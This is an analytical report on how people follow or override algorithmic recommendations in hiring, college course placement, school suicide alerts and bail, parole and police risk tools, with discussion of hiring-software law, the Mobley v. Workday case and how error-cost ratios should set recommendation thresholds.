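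The experiment probably overstates how readily an experienced recruiter would follow such advice on a real vacancy. Participants had little time, no colleagues to answer to and no stake in who got the job. They also had some reason to trust the AI, because it never recommended the unqualified applicant. But Wilson and colleagues chose the time limit to match real screening, where recruiters also spend about a minute on each résumé.

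### How both results can hold

People in both studies had trouble telling when the advice was wrong. The managers had interviews as well as résumés and often formed their own preferences, and they seem to have treated weak impressions as strong evidence. The participants in the experiment had only four similar résumés and no reason to prefer any of them, so they had little basis for overriding the advice.

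The advice also differed in quality. The job test predicted who would stay, so overriding it usually meant hiring people who left sooner. The simulated AI favoured one of two equally qualified groups, so following it was harmful. Even a test that predicts length of stay well on average could underrate one group of applicants, and the tenure results of Hoffman and colleagues don't rule this out.

One company could easily both follow bad advice and override good advice. At the first screening, its recruiters know little about an applicant beyond what the software has used, so they accept its ranking and any bias in it. At the final choice, its managers have met the candidates and override the software for people they like. This explanation fits both studies, but neither compares the two stages directly. If it is right, recruiters follow the software too readily at screening, where wrongly rejecting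 someone is a relatively more serious error, and managers override it too readily at the final choice, where a bad hire is relatively more serious.

An employer would need different records to find each problem. It can check a manager's overrides by tracking what happens to the people hired. To find biased screening, it would have to compare how often the tool and its users select people from different groups, across far more applications than any one recruiter sees.

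### When has a tool replaced human judgement?

Some laws on hiring software apply only if the software has largely taken over from a person. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, makes employers commission a yearly bias audit of such tools, publish a summary and notify applicants. It covers a tool that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, an employer does so if it:

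- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement

A tool's formal weight can understate its influence. Suppose an employer gives 35% of the marks for experience, 35% for education and 30% for the tool's score. The tool's score has the smallest weight, so the second condition does not apply. But if the remaining applicants have similar experience and education, the tool's score determines their order.

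The third condition comes closer to measuring influence, since it covers a recruiter who picks someone and then drops them because of the score. It is hard to enforce unless the recruiter recorded a choice before seeing the score. A recruiter who, like the experiment's participants, reads every résumé and sees the advice at the same time may never form a separate conclusion that the score could override. The employer could then argue that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiter follows the tool 90% of the time.

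Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so an outsider who finds no published audit cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or relies on its software too little to be covered. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but state auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

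California's privacy regulator has a narrower test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which employers must follow from 1 January 2027, cover tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decisions, meaning that the business uses a tool's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the employer must give applicants notice and information about the decision and, in some cases, let them opt out.

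A recruiter who approves a list without reading it fails this test, but one who understands the score and studies the résumés can pass even if they follow the score 90% of the time. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that part in 2025. The rules now depend on how the person reaches a decision, whereas the EU Court in *SCHUFA* looked at how often lenders refused people with poor scores.

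Employers that fall outside these rules are still subject to discrimination law. California's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, also cover software that only helps a person decide. Mills reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case concerns whether the company that supplies the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday in February 2023, arguing that its tools disproportionately screened out applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled.

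Workday replied that it only sold software. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead. She reasoned as follows:

1. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's "agents" as well as the employer.
2. A company can be an agent if employers hand over to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.
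3. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools rejected some applicants and recommended others, so they took part in the decision.
4. It makes no difference whether software or a person does the rejecting.

If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and reject everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the program has no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin also worried about a gap in the law. If a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, an employer who didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without this rule neither could the vendor.

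Lin's test is broader than California's privacy rules because it covers tools that take part in a decision a person still makes. But at that stage the court had to assume Mobley's allegations were true. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, and nobody has yet proved that its tools discriminated at all.

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. He had to meet only a "low bar" to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday had objected that it did not offer employment recommendations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). One of its tools labels an applicant's match with a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Such a label is closer to a prediction than a recommendation, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications may well treat "low"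 as a recommendation to reject the applicant.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group. Workday says that it made none of the decisions, that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer's recruiters decided whom to reject. If that is right, whether Workday acted as an agent would depend on the job.

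The two hiring studies support different sides of this argument. Participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues made every choice themselves and still passed on the AI's bias, so software can influence a decision even when a recruiter makes it. But the managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues varied widely in how often they overrode the same test, which supports Workday's view that a tool's influence differs between employers.

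Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare how often the same employer rejected older applicants before and after it switched a feature on. That requires applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the data the two sides have exchanged. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

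## Which errors matter most when schools and colleges sort students?

US community colleges admit nearly anyone who applies, and have traditionally used a short test to decide who may start college-level math and English. Students who score below a cut-off must first take a remedial course, which teaches basic skills and doesn't count towards a degree. Underplacement is sending a student to the remedial course when they would have passed the college-level one, and overplacement is sending a student to the college-level course when they will fail it.

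A placement is usually closer to a rule than to advice. *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) describes a registration block that keeps students out of the college-level course until they finish the remedial one or win an appeal. Students can still avoid the remedial course by taking neither course, and many do.

### What each error costs

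An underplaced student spends time and tuition on a course they don't need, and may give up before reaching the college-level course. An overplaced student may fail, and may hold back better-prepared classmates. Scott-Clayton, Crosta and Belfield (2012), in *Improving the Targeting of Treatment*, estimate that providing remedial courses costs nearly $7 billion a year nationally, or about $1,620 per student per course.

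Unprepared students don't clearly benefit from remediation. Most studies comparing students just above and below a test cut-off, including one of more than 250,000 students in Texas, have found that remediation has no effect or does harm. But an Ohio study found that students were more likely to finish a bachelor's degree in four years if the policy at their nearest college made them more likely to face a remedial requirement.

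*The Unintended Consequences of Test-Based Remediation* (Figlio and Özek, 2023) found that Florida middle school students just below the cut-off for remedial classes received more educational resources but sat in classes more segregated by race, social background and earlier achievement.

### How many students are in the wrong course?

Using records from two large community college systems, Scott-Clayton and colleagues estimated that tests severely misplaced about one in four test-takers in math and one in three in English. A severe underplacement is a remedial placement for someone likely to have earned a B or better in the college-level course. A severe overplacement is a college-level placement for someone likely to fail. CCRC's *Improving the Accuracy of Remedial Placement* (2015) gives these figures for the urban system in the study, as shares of all test-takers:

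| Subject | Sent to remediation | Severely underplaced | Severely overplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| English | 81% | 29% | 5% |

Underplacement was more common partly because the colleges sent so many students to remediation. Of every 100 math students, they placed 76 in remedial courses and 24 in college-level courses. Severe errors made up 19 of the 76 remedial placements (25%) and 5 of the 24 college-level placements (21%), so the two recommendations were about equally unreliable. The definition of severe underplacement leaves out students who would have earned a C, so the total number of underplaced students is higher.

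The placement tests gave colleges little evidence for deciding which students needed remediation. *Do High-Stakes Placement Exams Predict College Success?* (Scott-Clayton, 2012) reports that an algebra score could depend on as few as eight questions and that many students didn't know the result mattered. Also using measures such as high school grades could have cut severe errors by about 15% without changing the number of students in remediation.

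The selective labels problem arises here too, so researchers have to estimate how remedial students would have done in the college-level course:

1. Define success, for example as a B or better.
2. Among students who went straight into the college-level course, measure how the chance of success rises with the test score.
3. Extend that trend to students who scored below the cut-off.
4. Use it to estimate how many of the remedial students would have succeeded.

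The third step is weak. Scott-Clayton cites a rule of thumb that the method is reasonably accurate if no more than 25% of students go to remediation. In the urban system, about 80% did, so the method estimated the trend from the top fifth or quarter of students and extended it to everyone else.

*A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021) later made it possible to check this step. It reports a randomised trial that compared placement by test with placement by an algorithm. At one college, almost every student qualified for the college-level course under at least one of the two systems, and the trial randomly assigned which system placed them. The researchers could therefore see the results of students whom the test would have kept out.

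In English, a model based only on students whom the test would have let in had an average squared error of 0.39, while a model that also used the other students had an error of 0.23. The first model was less accurate than giving every student a 50% chance of passing, which would have produced an error of 0.25. In math, the two models' errors were 0.23 and 0.22. These results come from only one college, but they suggest that the estimate of one in four for math is more trustworthy than the estimate of one in three for English.

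### The seven-college trial

The trial covered 12,544 students at community colleges in New York State. The algorithm used high school grades, time since leaving school and, at most colleges, test scores to predict each student's chance of earning a C or better in the college-level course. Neither students nor teachers knew which system had made a placement.

Teachers in each department chose the cut-off, the lowest predicted chance of success that would get a student into the college-level course. The researchers gave them spreadsheets showing the likely results of each cut-off. In one hypothetical example, a college currently places 30% of students in college-level math, and half of them pass. With a cut-off of 45%, the algorithm would place 40% of students there, and 60% of those would pass. The pass rate is higher than the cut-off because most of the students placed in the course have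 a better than 45% chance of passing.

Bergman and colleagues report that teachers chose cut-offs that would keep pass rates unchanged. Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023), in their follow-up of the same trial, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment*, add that some instead kept the share of students in college-level courses constant. With better predictions, a college that holds its pass rate constant can place more students in those courses, while one that holds its placement rate constant places the same number and expects more of them to pass.

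Neither paper explains why pass rates mattered so much to teachers. One plausible reason is that people notice when more students fail, but nobody counts the students a college held back needlessly. Keeping the pass rate constant also let departments avoid arguing about how bad each error is.

The algorithm placed 49% of students in a higher English course than the test would have and 6% in a lower one. In math, it placed 15% higher and 8% lower. The share of students who passed college-level English in the first term rose by 7 percentage points, and the share who passed college-level math rose by 2. Students passed about the same proportion of the college credits they attempted as before.

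The long-term results are more surprising. The researchers knew where each system would have placed every student, so they could look only at students the two systems would have placed differently. The table shows how many of these students completed the college-level course with a C or better within nine terms. The figures are calculated from Litschwartz and colleagues' estimates for the New York colleges.

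| Students on whom the systems disagreed | Completed after remedial placement | Completed after college-level placement |
|---|---|---|
| English, algorithm favoured college level | 39% | 44% |
| Math, algorithm favoured college level | 31% | 36% |
| English, algorithm favoured remediation | 30% | 37% |
| Math, algorithm favoured remediation | 27% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. When Litschwartz and colleagues added data from a second trial at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, moving up raised completion by about 8 points in both subjects.

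The benefit seems to have come from letting more students into college-level courses, even though the algorithm predicted grades better than the test. If the algorithm had helped by matching students to the right course, the students it moved down should have gained too. In English, those students did worse and were also 5 percentage points less likely to earn a qualification or transfer to a four-year college.

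A good prediction of who will fail can lead to a bad recommendation. A student who would fail the college-level course counts as overplaced in it, but remediation is the better choice only if it improves their chances. Some students would fail either way, like the "hopeless" defendants in the bail studies, and others may drop out because of the extra course. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) similarly finds that the people at highest risk are not always those who benefit most from help, though limited data can make that benefit hard to predict.

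The trial doesn't show that remediation is useless for the weakest students, because both systems placed them in it and nobody saw how they would have done without it. Most other students' placements didn't change either. Across all 29,999 students in the two trials, the new systems had no reliable effect on the main outcomes.

Underplacement also fell more heavily on Black students and women. At the college where nearly everyone qualified under one system or the other, Black students scored at least 0.37 standard deviations lower on the math test than white students who were equally likely to pass the course. Women scored about 0.30 lower than equally able men, so a single test cut-off would underplace more students from both groups. The algorithm's scores had a gap of at most 0.07 for Black students and almost none for women. Even so, Kopko and colleagues found that the gaps in course completion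 had not narrowed after nine terms.

Correcting underplacement can also cost the college money. Kopko and colleagues estimate that the algorithm saved society $140 per student and saved students $80 each in tuition and fees. But the college paid $70 more to place each student and sold fewer remedial credits. A college that looked only at its budget would have little reason to fix underplacement.

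### The cost judgement behind a cut-off

The threshold rule for bail also works here. If p is a student's chance of passing, U the cost of an underplacement and O the cost of an overplacement, the college-level course is at least as good a bet when

p ≥ O / (O + U).

A cut-off of t therefore makes sense if O/U equals t / (1 − t). For a "remedial" recommendation, this ratio compares the cost of ignoring a correct one, which results in overplacement, with the cost of following a wrong one, which results in underplacement. The cut-offs below come from Kopko and colleagues, and the implied ratios are calculated with the formula. Two colleges used the algorithm only for English.

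| College | Math cut-off | Implied ratio | English cut-off | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.35 | 61% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 73% | 2.7 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.67 | 45% | 0.82 |
| 4 | – | – | 54% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 6 | – | – | 50% | 1.0 |
| 7 | 45% | 0.82 | 63% | 1.7 |

In math, College 1 acted as if an overplacement were about a third as bad as an underplacement, and College 2 as if it were 2.7 times as bad. Both colleges mostly kept their existing pass rates or placement rates without examining the relative harm those rates implied. Their teachers probably disagreed much less than these ratios suggest about the harm of failing a course.

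The formula also assumes that remediation does no harm to a student who would have failed the college-level course, which the trial gives reason to doubt. A better test is to compare the number of unsuccessful attempts and the number of completions that remediation prevented. Kopko and colleagues found that among students whom the algorithm moved down in English, about 12 fewer per 100 ever took the college-level course and 7 fewer completed it, so about 5 fewer took it without completing it. Remediation was worthwhile for this group only if avoiding one unsuccessful attempt is worth at least 1.4 completed courses, which is hard to believe when students need the course to graduate.

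Caution is easier to defend in math, where 16 fewer students per 100 took the course and 5 fewer completed it, so remediation spared 11 an unsuccessful attempt. The benefit and harm of remediation balance if an unsuccessful attempt is about half as bad as losing a completed course. Both calculations leave out the time and money students spent on the remedial course.

### Students who can reject the advice

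Scott-Clayton reports that an earlier study examined the effect of ignoring a remedial recommendation by comparing students at 57 community colleges who ignored it with students who followed it. Those who ignored it and went straight into the college-level course were much more likely to pass that course, mainly because few of the students who followed the recommendation ever attempted it. But students who ignore a placement may be more able or more determined than those who accept it.

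The seven-college trial avoids this problem because the algorithm in effect overrode the test for a random half of the students on whom the two disagreed. When the test recommended remediation and the algorithm didn't, ignoring the test helped. That result applies to students with low scores but fairly good grades, and the algorithm chose when to override the test. Students deciding for themselves whether to ignore it might do better or worse.

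Godfrey (2025), in *How Does Course Recommendation Impact Student Outcomes?*, studied a large public university that recommends a first writing course to new students but lets them choose. The recommendation is based on a questionnaire about their writing experience and confidence. The university advises students who score 17 or more to take the standard first-year writing course, and those who score 16 or less to take a preliminary course first.

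Godfrey compared students just below the cut-off with those just above it, using records of about 21,700 students from 2014 to 2019. The two groups should be nearly identical except for the advice they received. Their grades and pass rates in the standard course did not differ detectably, and Godfrey concludes that a remedial recommendation does no harm near the cut-off when students are free to reject it.

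This measures the effect of receiving the advice, not of rejecting it. Students who reject it take the same course they would have taken without it, so any difference between the groups must come mostly from students who followed it, or from the discouragement of being told they need help. The result is therefore weak evidence that the preliminary course did little for students near the cut-off who took it, and that skipping it would have done them little harm.

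The study could easily have missed an effect, though. Nearly 99% of students at this university pass the writing course, and the estimate for pass rates has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the failure rate could have doubled without the study detecting it. Grades are a more sensitive measure, but if only 30% of the students near the cut-off followed the advice, the preliminary course could still have raised or lowered their grades by about three points out of 100.

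It is also unclear how many students followed the advice. According to the paper's text, 1,377 students complied with a remedial recommendation and 2,234 rejected it, a compliance rate of 38%, but a table in the same paper lists the rate as 70%. The difference in estimated family income across the cut-off was borderline statistically significant, which raises some doubt about whether the two groups were alike. Godfrey had no data on time to graduation, so the study can't measure delay, one of the main harms of following a wrong recommendation.

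Even a flawless version would provide little evidence about community colleges. In the New York trial, only about 55% of students passed college-level math and 61% English, so a bad choice of course could do far more harm there. A college could measure that harm by reminding a random half of its remedial students that they may choose the harder course, then comparing how the two halves do over several years.

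### When a missed alert may be fatal

Some schools use software that scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff to signs that a student may be suicidal. A student may die if staff ignore a correct alert, while acting on a false one may lead to an awkward conversation or a police visit to the family's home in the middle of the night.

Suppose 2% of alerts are correct, and ignoring a correct one does 1,000 units of harm. If a false alert leads to a private talk with a counsellor, which does 1 unit of harm, staff should arrange the talk whenever the chance that the alert is correct exceeds 0.1%. If it leads to a police visit, which does 50 units, the threshold is about 5%. Staff should therefore follow up every alert with a talk, but send the police only when something else suggests danger, such as a message that mentions a plan for that evening. A college deciding whether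 to put a student in a remedial course has no such range of responses, unless it also offers the college-level course with extra support.

As with remediation, the threshold depends on how much harm the response would prevent. If a talk would save only one in ten of the students who would otherwise die, the cost of skipping it falls from 1,000 to 100, and the threshold for a talk rises to about 1%. False alerts can also make later danger harder to spot. A student who has to explain a sad poem to the head teacher may stop writing about such feelings where the software can see them or confiding in adults at school. If only 2% of alerts are correct, there are 49 false ones for each correct one, so even small losses of trust can add up to serious harm.

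Schools will struggle to learn how accurate the alerts are. When staff step in and the student comes to no harm, they may have prevented a death, or the student may not have been in danger. Measured accuracy also depends on whether an alert counts as correct only when the student is planning suicide or whenever the student is in distress. The same software looks far more accurate under the second definition.

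A staff member who fears blame for ignoring a correct alert may call the police at a 2% chance of danger, because the student and the family suffer most of the harm if the alert is false.

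## How should error costs set the point at which a system recommends?

The New York colleges mostly chose their placement cut-offs without asking how much harm each error did. A designer can instead calculate the recommendation threshold from the error costs. Suppose a bail tool sorts 1,000 defendants into five groups of 200, with calibrated risks of 5%, 10%, 30%, 45% and 60%. As before, a needless detention costs 1 and a missed danger costs 4.

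| Predicted risk | Would do harm | Harmless | Cost of releasing all 200 | Cost of detaining all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 40 | 190 |
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 80 | 180 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 240 | 140 |
| 45% | 90 | 110 | 360 | 110 |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 480 | 80 |

These costs imply a threshold of 0.2, so the tool recommends detaining the three riskiest groups. If judges always follow it, the total cost is 40 + 80 + 140 + 110 + 80 = 450. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool recommends detaining only the riskiest group, and the total is 800. If both errors cost 1, the lower threshold would be worse, with a total of 360 compared with 260 for the higher one.

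Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 prevents 150 more harms and jails 250 more harmless people. At 0.2, the tool recommends detaining 600 people, 330 of whom would have done no harm. The tool's risk estimates are exactly right, so anyone who finds 330 intolerable has to object either to counting a missed harm as four times as bad as detaining a harmless person, or to trading one person's liberty for another's safety.

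Nobody knows that the ratio is exactly 4, but in this example it doesn't have to be.

| A missed danger is this many times as bad as a needless detention | Groups to detain | Harmless people detained | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.7 | None | 0 | 300 |
| 0.7 to 1.2 | 60% | 80 | 180 |
| 1.2 to 2.3 | 45% and 60% | 190 | 90 |
| 2.3 to 9 | 30%, 45% and 60% | 330 | 30 |
| 9 to 19 | All but 5% | 510 | 10 |
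| More than 19 | All | 700 | 0 |

Ratios of 3 and 8 lead to the same recommendations, while ratios of 2 and 3 lead to different recommendations for 200 defendants. A designer can test the range of ratios that people defend and publish the points at which the recommendations change. Real scores are usually spread more evenly, so a small change in the ratio will move some people across the threshold. But the choice between release and detention matters least for those people, because the two have almost the same expected cost.

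### Counting caution twice

With a threshold of 0.2, "detain" means only that the risk is above 20%. In the example, 45% of the people who get this recommendation would do harm. A judge who takes it to mean "probably dangerous", and then leans towards caution because missed dangers are so serious, counts the same concern twice. If the judge believes that 75% of these people would do harm, he or she will override the recommendation only on counter-evidence with a likelihood ratio above 12, when about 3.3 would be enough.

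The duplication can also happen before the judge sees anything, if developers weight missed dangers more heavily in training and the county then applies a threshold of 0.2 to the resulting scores. Each step looks reasonable to the people responsible for it, but with a weight of 4, the true threshold falls to about 6%. The tool then recommends detaining the 10% group as well, which raises the total cost from 450 to 550.

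In *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016) used more than 28,000 cases to build a model that forecasts whether a defendant will be arrested for domestic violence again within two years. Many of the people they consulted thought it far worse to release someone who would commit a brutal assault than to detain someone harmless. The model therefore requires very strong evidence to classify a defendant as a good risk, but weaker evidence to classify one as a bad risk. When it forecast no new arrest, it was right about 90% of the time, whereas about 80% of released defendants in general were not arrested again.

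When such a model labels someone a "bad risk", a magistrate cannot assume that a new arrest is more likely than not. Berk and colleagues did not know how magistrates would use the forecasts, but imagined that a forecast might sometimes determine the decision unless strong evidence contradicted it. In those cases, a magistrate would need to know how often "bad risk" is correct and that the label already includes a margin for safety.

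### Why advice needs a different threshold

The threshold of 0.2 is best if the tool decides alone or if judges always follow it. It is generally not best when the tool advises a judge who has information the tool lacks. This is Proposition 6 in McLaughlin and Spiess, and their example with random numbers shows why. In that example, a defendant does harm when the judge's signal H and the algorithm's signal M add up to at least 1, so the risk based on the algorithm's information alone is M. The table gives the average social cost per defendant, again with costs of 1 and 4 and no deviation penalty.

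| "Detain" when M is above | Software decides alone | Software advises a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

Missing a dangerous defendant does more harm than detaining a safe one, so software that decides alone should detain even when the risk is low. A judge can weigh those harms without the tool's help, and mainly needs to learn whether M is high or low. With a cut-off of 0.2, the tool recommends detention in 80% of cases, so the judge learns little from a recommendation to detain. The judge learns more with a cut-off of 0.5, which divides the cases evenly.

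The cut-off of 0.5 depends on the random numbers being evenly spread, and another distribution would give a different cut-off. The judge must also know the cut-off. At 0.5, the system recommends release even for defendants with a 40% risk, whom the judge should detain if anything at the hearing looks worrying. A judge who simply obeyed would have a cost of 0.63 (the middle column), which is worse than the 0.40 for a judge with no tool. A designer therefore can't be sure which cut-off is right without knowing whether judges will treat the output as information or as an instruction.

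A deviation penalty also changes the best threshold. According to Proposition 7, a recommendation that judges follow too readily should be given less often. If judges are afraid to override "detain", the tool should recommend release in some borderline cases where it would otherwise recommend detention, so that fewer defendants face a judge with distorted incentives. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this for small penalties and under some conditions. One condition is that the judge's and the algorithm's private information are independent given the facts they share. They note that the threshold can move in the opposite direction in unusual cases.

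How much the adjustment helps depends on the penalty. The next table applies their example to the penalties considered earlier, with the best cut-off in brackets.

| Advice | No penalty | Penalty of 6 for errors against "detain" | Penalty of 20 for errors against either recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| "Detain" above 0.5, otherwise "release" | 0.200 | 0.207 | 0.472 |
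| The same two options with the best cut-off | 0.200 (0.50) | 0.207 (0.52) | 0.350 (0.25) |
| "Detain", "release" or no recommendation, with the best cut-offs | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.187 |

With a penalty of 6, moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.52 undoes only about 4% of the harm the penalty causes. The gain is much larger if judges are very afraid of contradicting either recommendation. Following "release" too readily then does the most damage, so the best cut-off falls to 0.25 and the tool recommends release half as often. This change makes the tool better than having no tool, when before it was worse.

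Designers rarely know how large the penalty is, though, and it can change. If they set the system to recommend "detain" less often because judges are afraid to override that recommendation, and judges later lose that fear, the cut-off will be wrong.

### When to withhold a recommendation

The last row of the table adds a third option, in which the tool makes no recommendation and the judge faces no penalty for either choice. This helps even without any penalties, because three messages can carry more information than two. When penalties are large, it also lets the judge use private evidence. In the right-hand column, the best tool recommends release when M is below 0.13 and detention when M is above 0.60, and leaves the cases in between to the judge.

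McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a tool with this third option can always do at least as well as the judge alone and the software alone (Proposition 8). If the tool never makes a recommendation, the judge decides as they would have without it. If it always recommends what the software would have decided, it can't do worse than the software, because a judge who fears the penalty overrides only when the case for it is especially strong. The designer can start with whichever of these is better and try to improve on it.

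Withholding can help even when it only removes information. In a second example, the judge sees an exact risk score and both errors cost 1, but the judge pays a penalty of 2 for wrongly releasing someone who scored above 50%. The risk is the average of H and M. The average social cost works out as:

- 0.375 if the judge sees no score
- 0.354 if the judge sees every score and fears the penalty
- 0.340 if the tool hides scores between about 40% and 60%
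- 0.333 if the judge sees every score and there is no penalty

Hiding the middle scores removes about two-thirds of the harm the penalty causes. These scores are the least useful for telling which choice is better, so the judge loses little by not seeing them.

The benefit disappears if judges don't treat a missing recommendation as neutral. They may take it as a sign that the case is alarming, or critics may ask why a judge released someone without a recommendation to do so. The model also assumes that judges use their own evidence well. In the mid-Atlantic city where about 90% of judges performed worse than the algorithm, leaving borderline cases to them could easily have made decisions worse.

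### A ratio of 10 to 1 in Philadelphia

Berk argues in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions* that building a forecasting tool without specifying a cost ratio for its errors amounts to choosing a ratio of 1. Parole forecasts had almost always done this, which meant that releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime counted as no worse than keeping someone in prison who would have behaved perfectly. Berk writes that a parole board could avoid ever releasing a dangerous prisoner by treating every prisoner as Darth Vader, or avoid ever refusing a safe one by treating every prisoner as Luke Skywalker.

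In 2005, Philadelphia's probation and parole department asked for a way to forecast which of its clients would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. About one in a hundred were. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) shows that, without a cost ratio, ordinary regression flagged 2 people out of 30,000, because predicting "no murder" for everyone is right 99% of the time.

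They then asked officials how bad each error would be. Missing a future murderer seemed very harmful, while a false alarm would mainly mean extra supervision and services for someone who might benefit from them anyway. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", the officials said a missed murderer was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers used a random forest, which takes a majority vote among hundreds of decision trees. They trained each tree on a sample with a larger share of murder cases than the real population, and adjusted the mix until the model made about ten false alarms for each case it missed.

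The resulting model flagged 1,901 of the 30,000 people. Of these, 137 were later charged and 1,764 were not. The model missed another 185 people who were charged. About 7% of flagged people were charged, roughly seven times the average rate.

However, having ten false alarms for each missed case does not mean that a false alarm is a tenth as bad as a miss. In the example with 1,000 defendants, the cost ratio is 4, but there are 11 needless detentions for each missed danger. If a missed murderer really is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging someone is worthwhile only when their risk is above 1/11, or about 9%. The people the model flagged had a lower average risk than that. With the officials' ratio, the model's total error cost was 1,764 + 185 × 10 = 3,614, compared with 322 × 10 = 3,220 for flagging nobody. The model also did worse on the researchers' separate test data, with a total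 of 4,173 compared with 3,450 for flagging nobody.

The flags break even only if a missed murderer is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, or 15 times on the test data. Bushway (2013), in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, also works backwards, asking what cost ratio would justify using incarceration records in hiring. A ratio of 15 may be reasonable in Philadelphia, since false alarms hardly troubled the officials, but if so, "10 to 1" didn't express what they thought. Berk and colleagues also tried ratios from 7 to 12, and the officials had no misgivings about any of the results. That could mean that the choice of ratio mattered little, or that the officials found it hard to connect a ratio with its consequences.

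These calculations assume that closer supervision would have prevented every murder by someone the model identified. Nobody knew whether it would, and the researchers called for randomised trials to find out. If supervision prevented only half of these murders, the break-even ratio would double.

Philadelphia judges then asked for the murder forecasts to help with bail decisions. The ratio chosen for extra supervision shouldn't carry over, because a false alarm could now put someone in jail. If a needless stay in jail is five times as bad as needless supervision, the ratio falls from 10 to 2 and the threshold rises from 9% to 33%, far above a flagged person's 7% risk.

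### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

Police in Durham, in north-east England, adopted a similar method for people they had just arrested. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was a random forest of 509 trees, trained on about 104,000 arrests from 2008 to 2012. It forecast whether a suspect would commit a serious offence within two years ("high" risk), only lesser offences ("moderate") or none ("low"). Suspects with a moderate forecast could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let them avoid prosecution. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that a high forecast made suspects ineligible.

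The police force chose the cost ratios. It thought the worst error was a low-risk forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence, and the developers built the model to avoid that error, accepting more false alarms. Urwin, who worked for the force, tested the model in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016) on 14,882 arrests from 2013 that were not in its training data. The table shows the results as percentages of these arrests.

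| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

The model rarely made the error the force feared most. Only 2.4% of low forecasts were followed by a serious offence. On that basis, the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes the system as "98% accurate" at avoiding this error. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 88% of all the suspects committed no serious offence.

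It also concerns the wrong boundary for Checkpoint. The programme took people with moderate forecasts, so the dangerous mistake was to rate a future serious offender as moderate. This happened almost seven times as often as the error the force had concentrated on. Two-thirds of high forecasts led to the opposite mistake, excluding someone who would not have committed a serious offence. Excluding everyone with a high forecast is therefore worthwhile only if wrongly diverting a serious offender from prosecution is at least twice as bad as wrongly excluding someone else. That ratio seems easy to defend if prosecution would prevent the serious offence, as the comparison assumes.

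HART may have added to existing caution, since custody officers already tended to err on the safe side before the force commissioned the tool, according to the Law Gazette. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argues that a cautious tool infringes the rights of more detainees, and that the right balance depends on the social and political context. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), co-written by two people who worked on HART, proposes a checklist on which police would justify any precautionary approach to missed dangers. It also stresses that officers kept their discretion, and reports that their forecasts agreed with the model's only 55.5% of the time.

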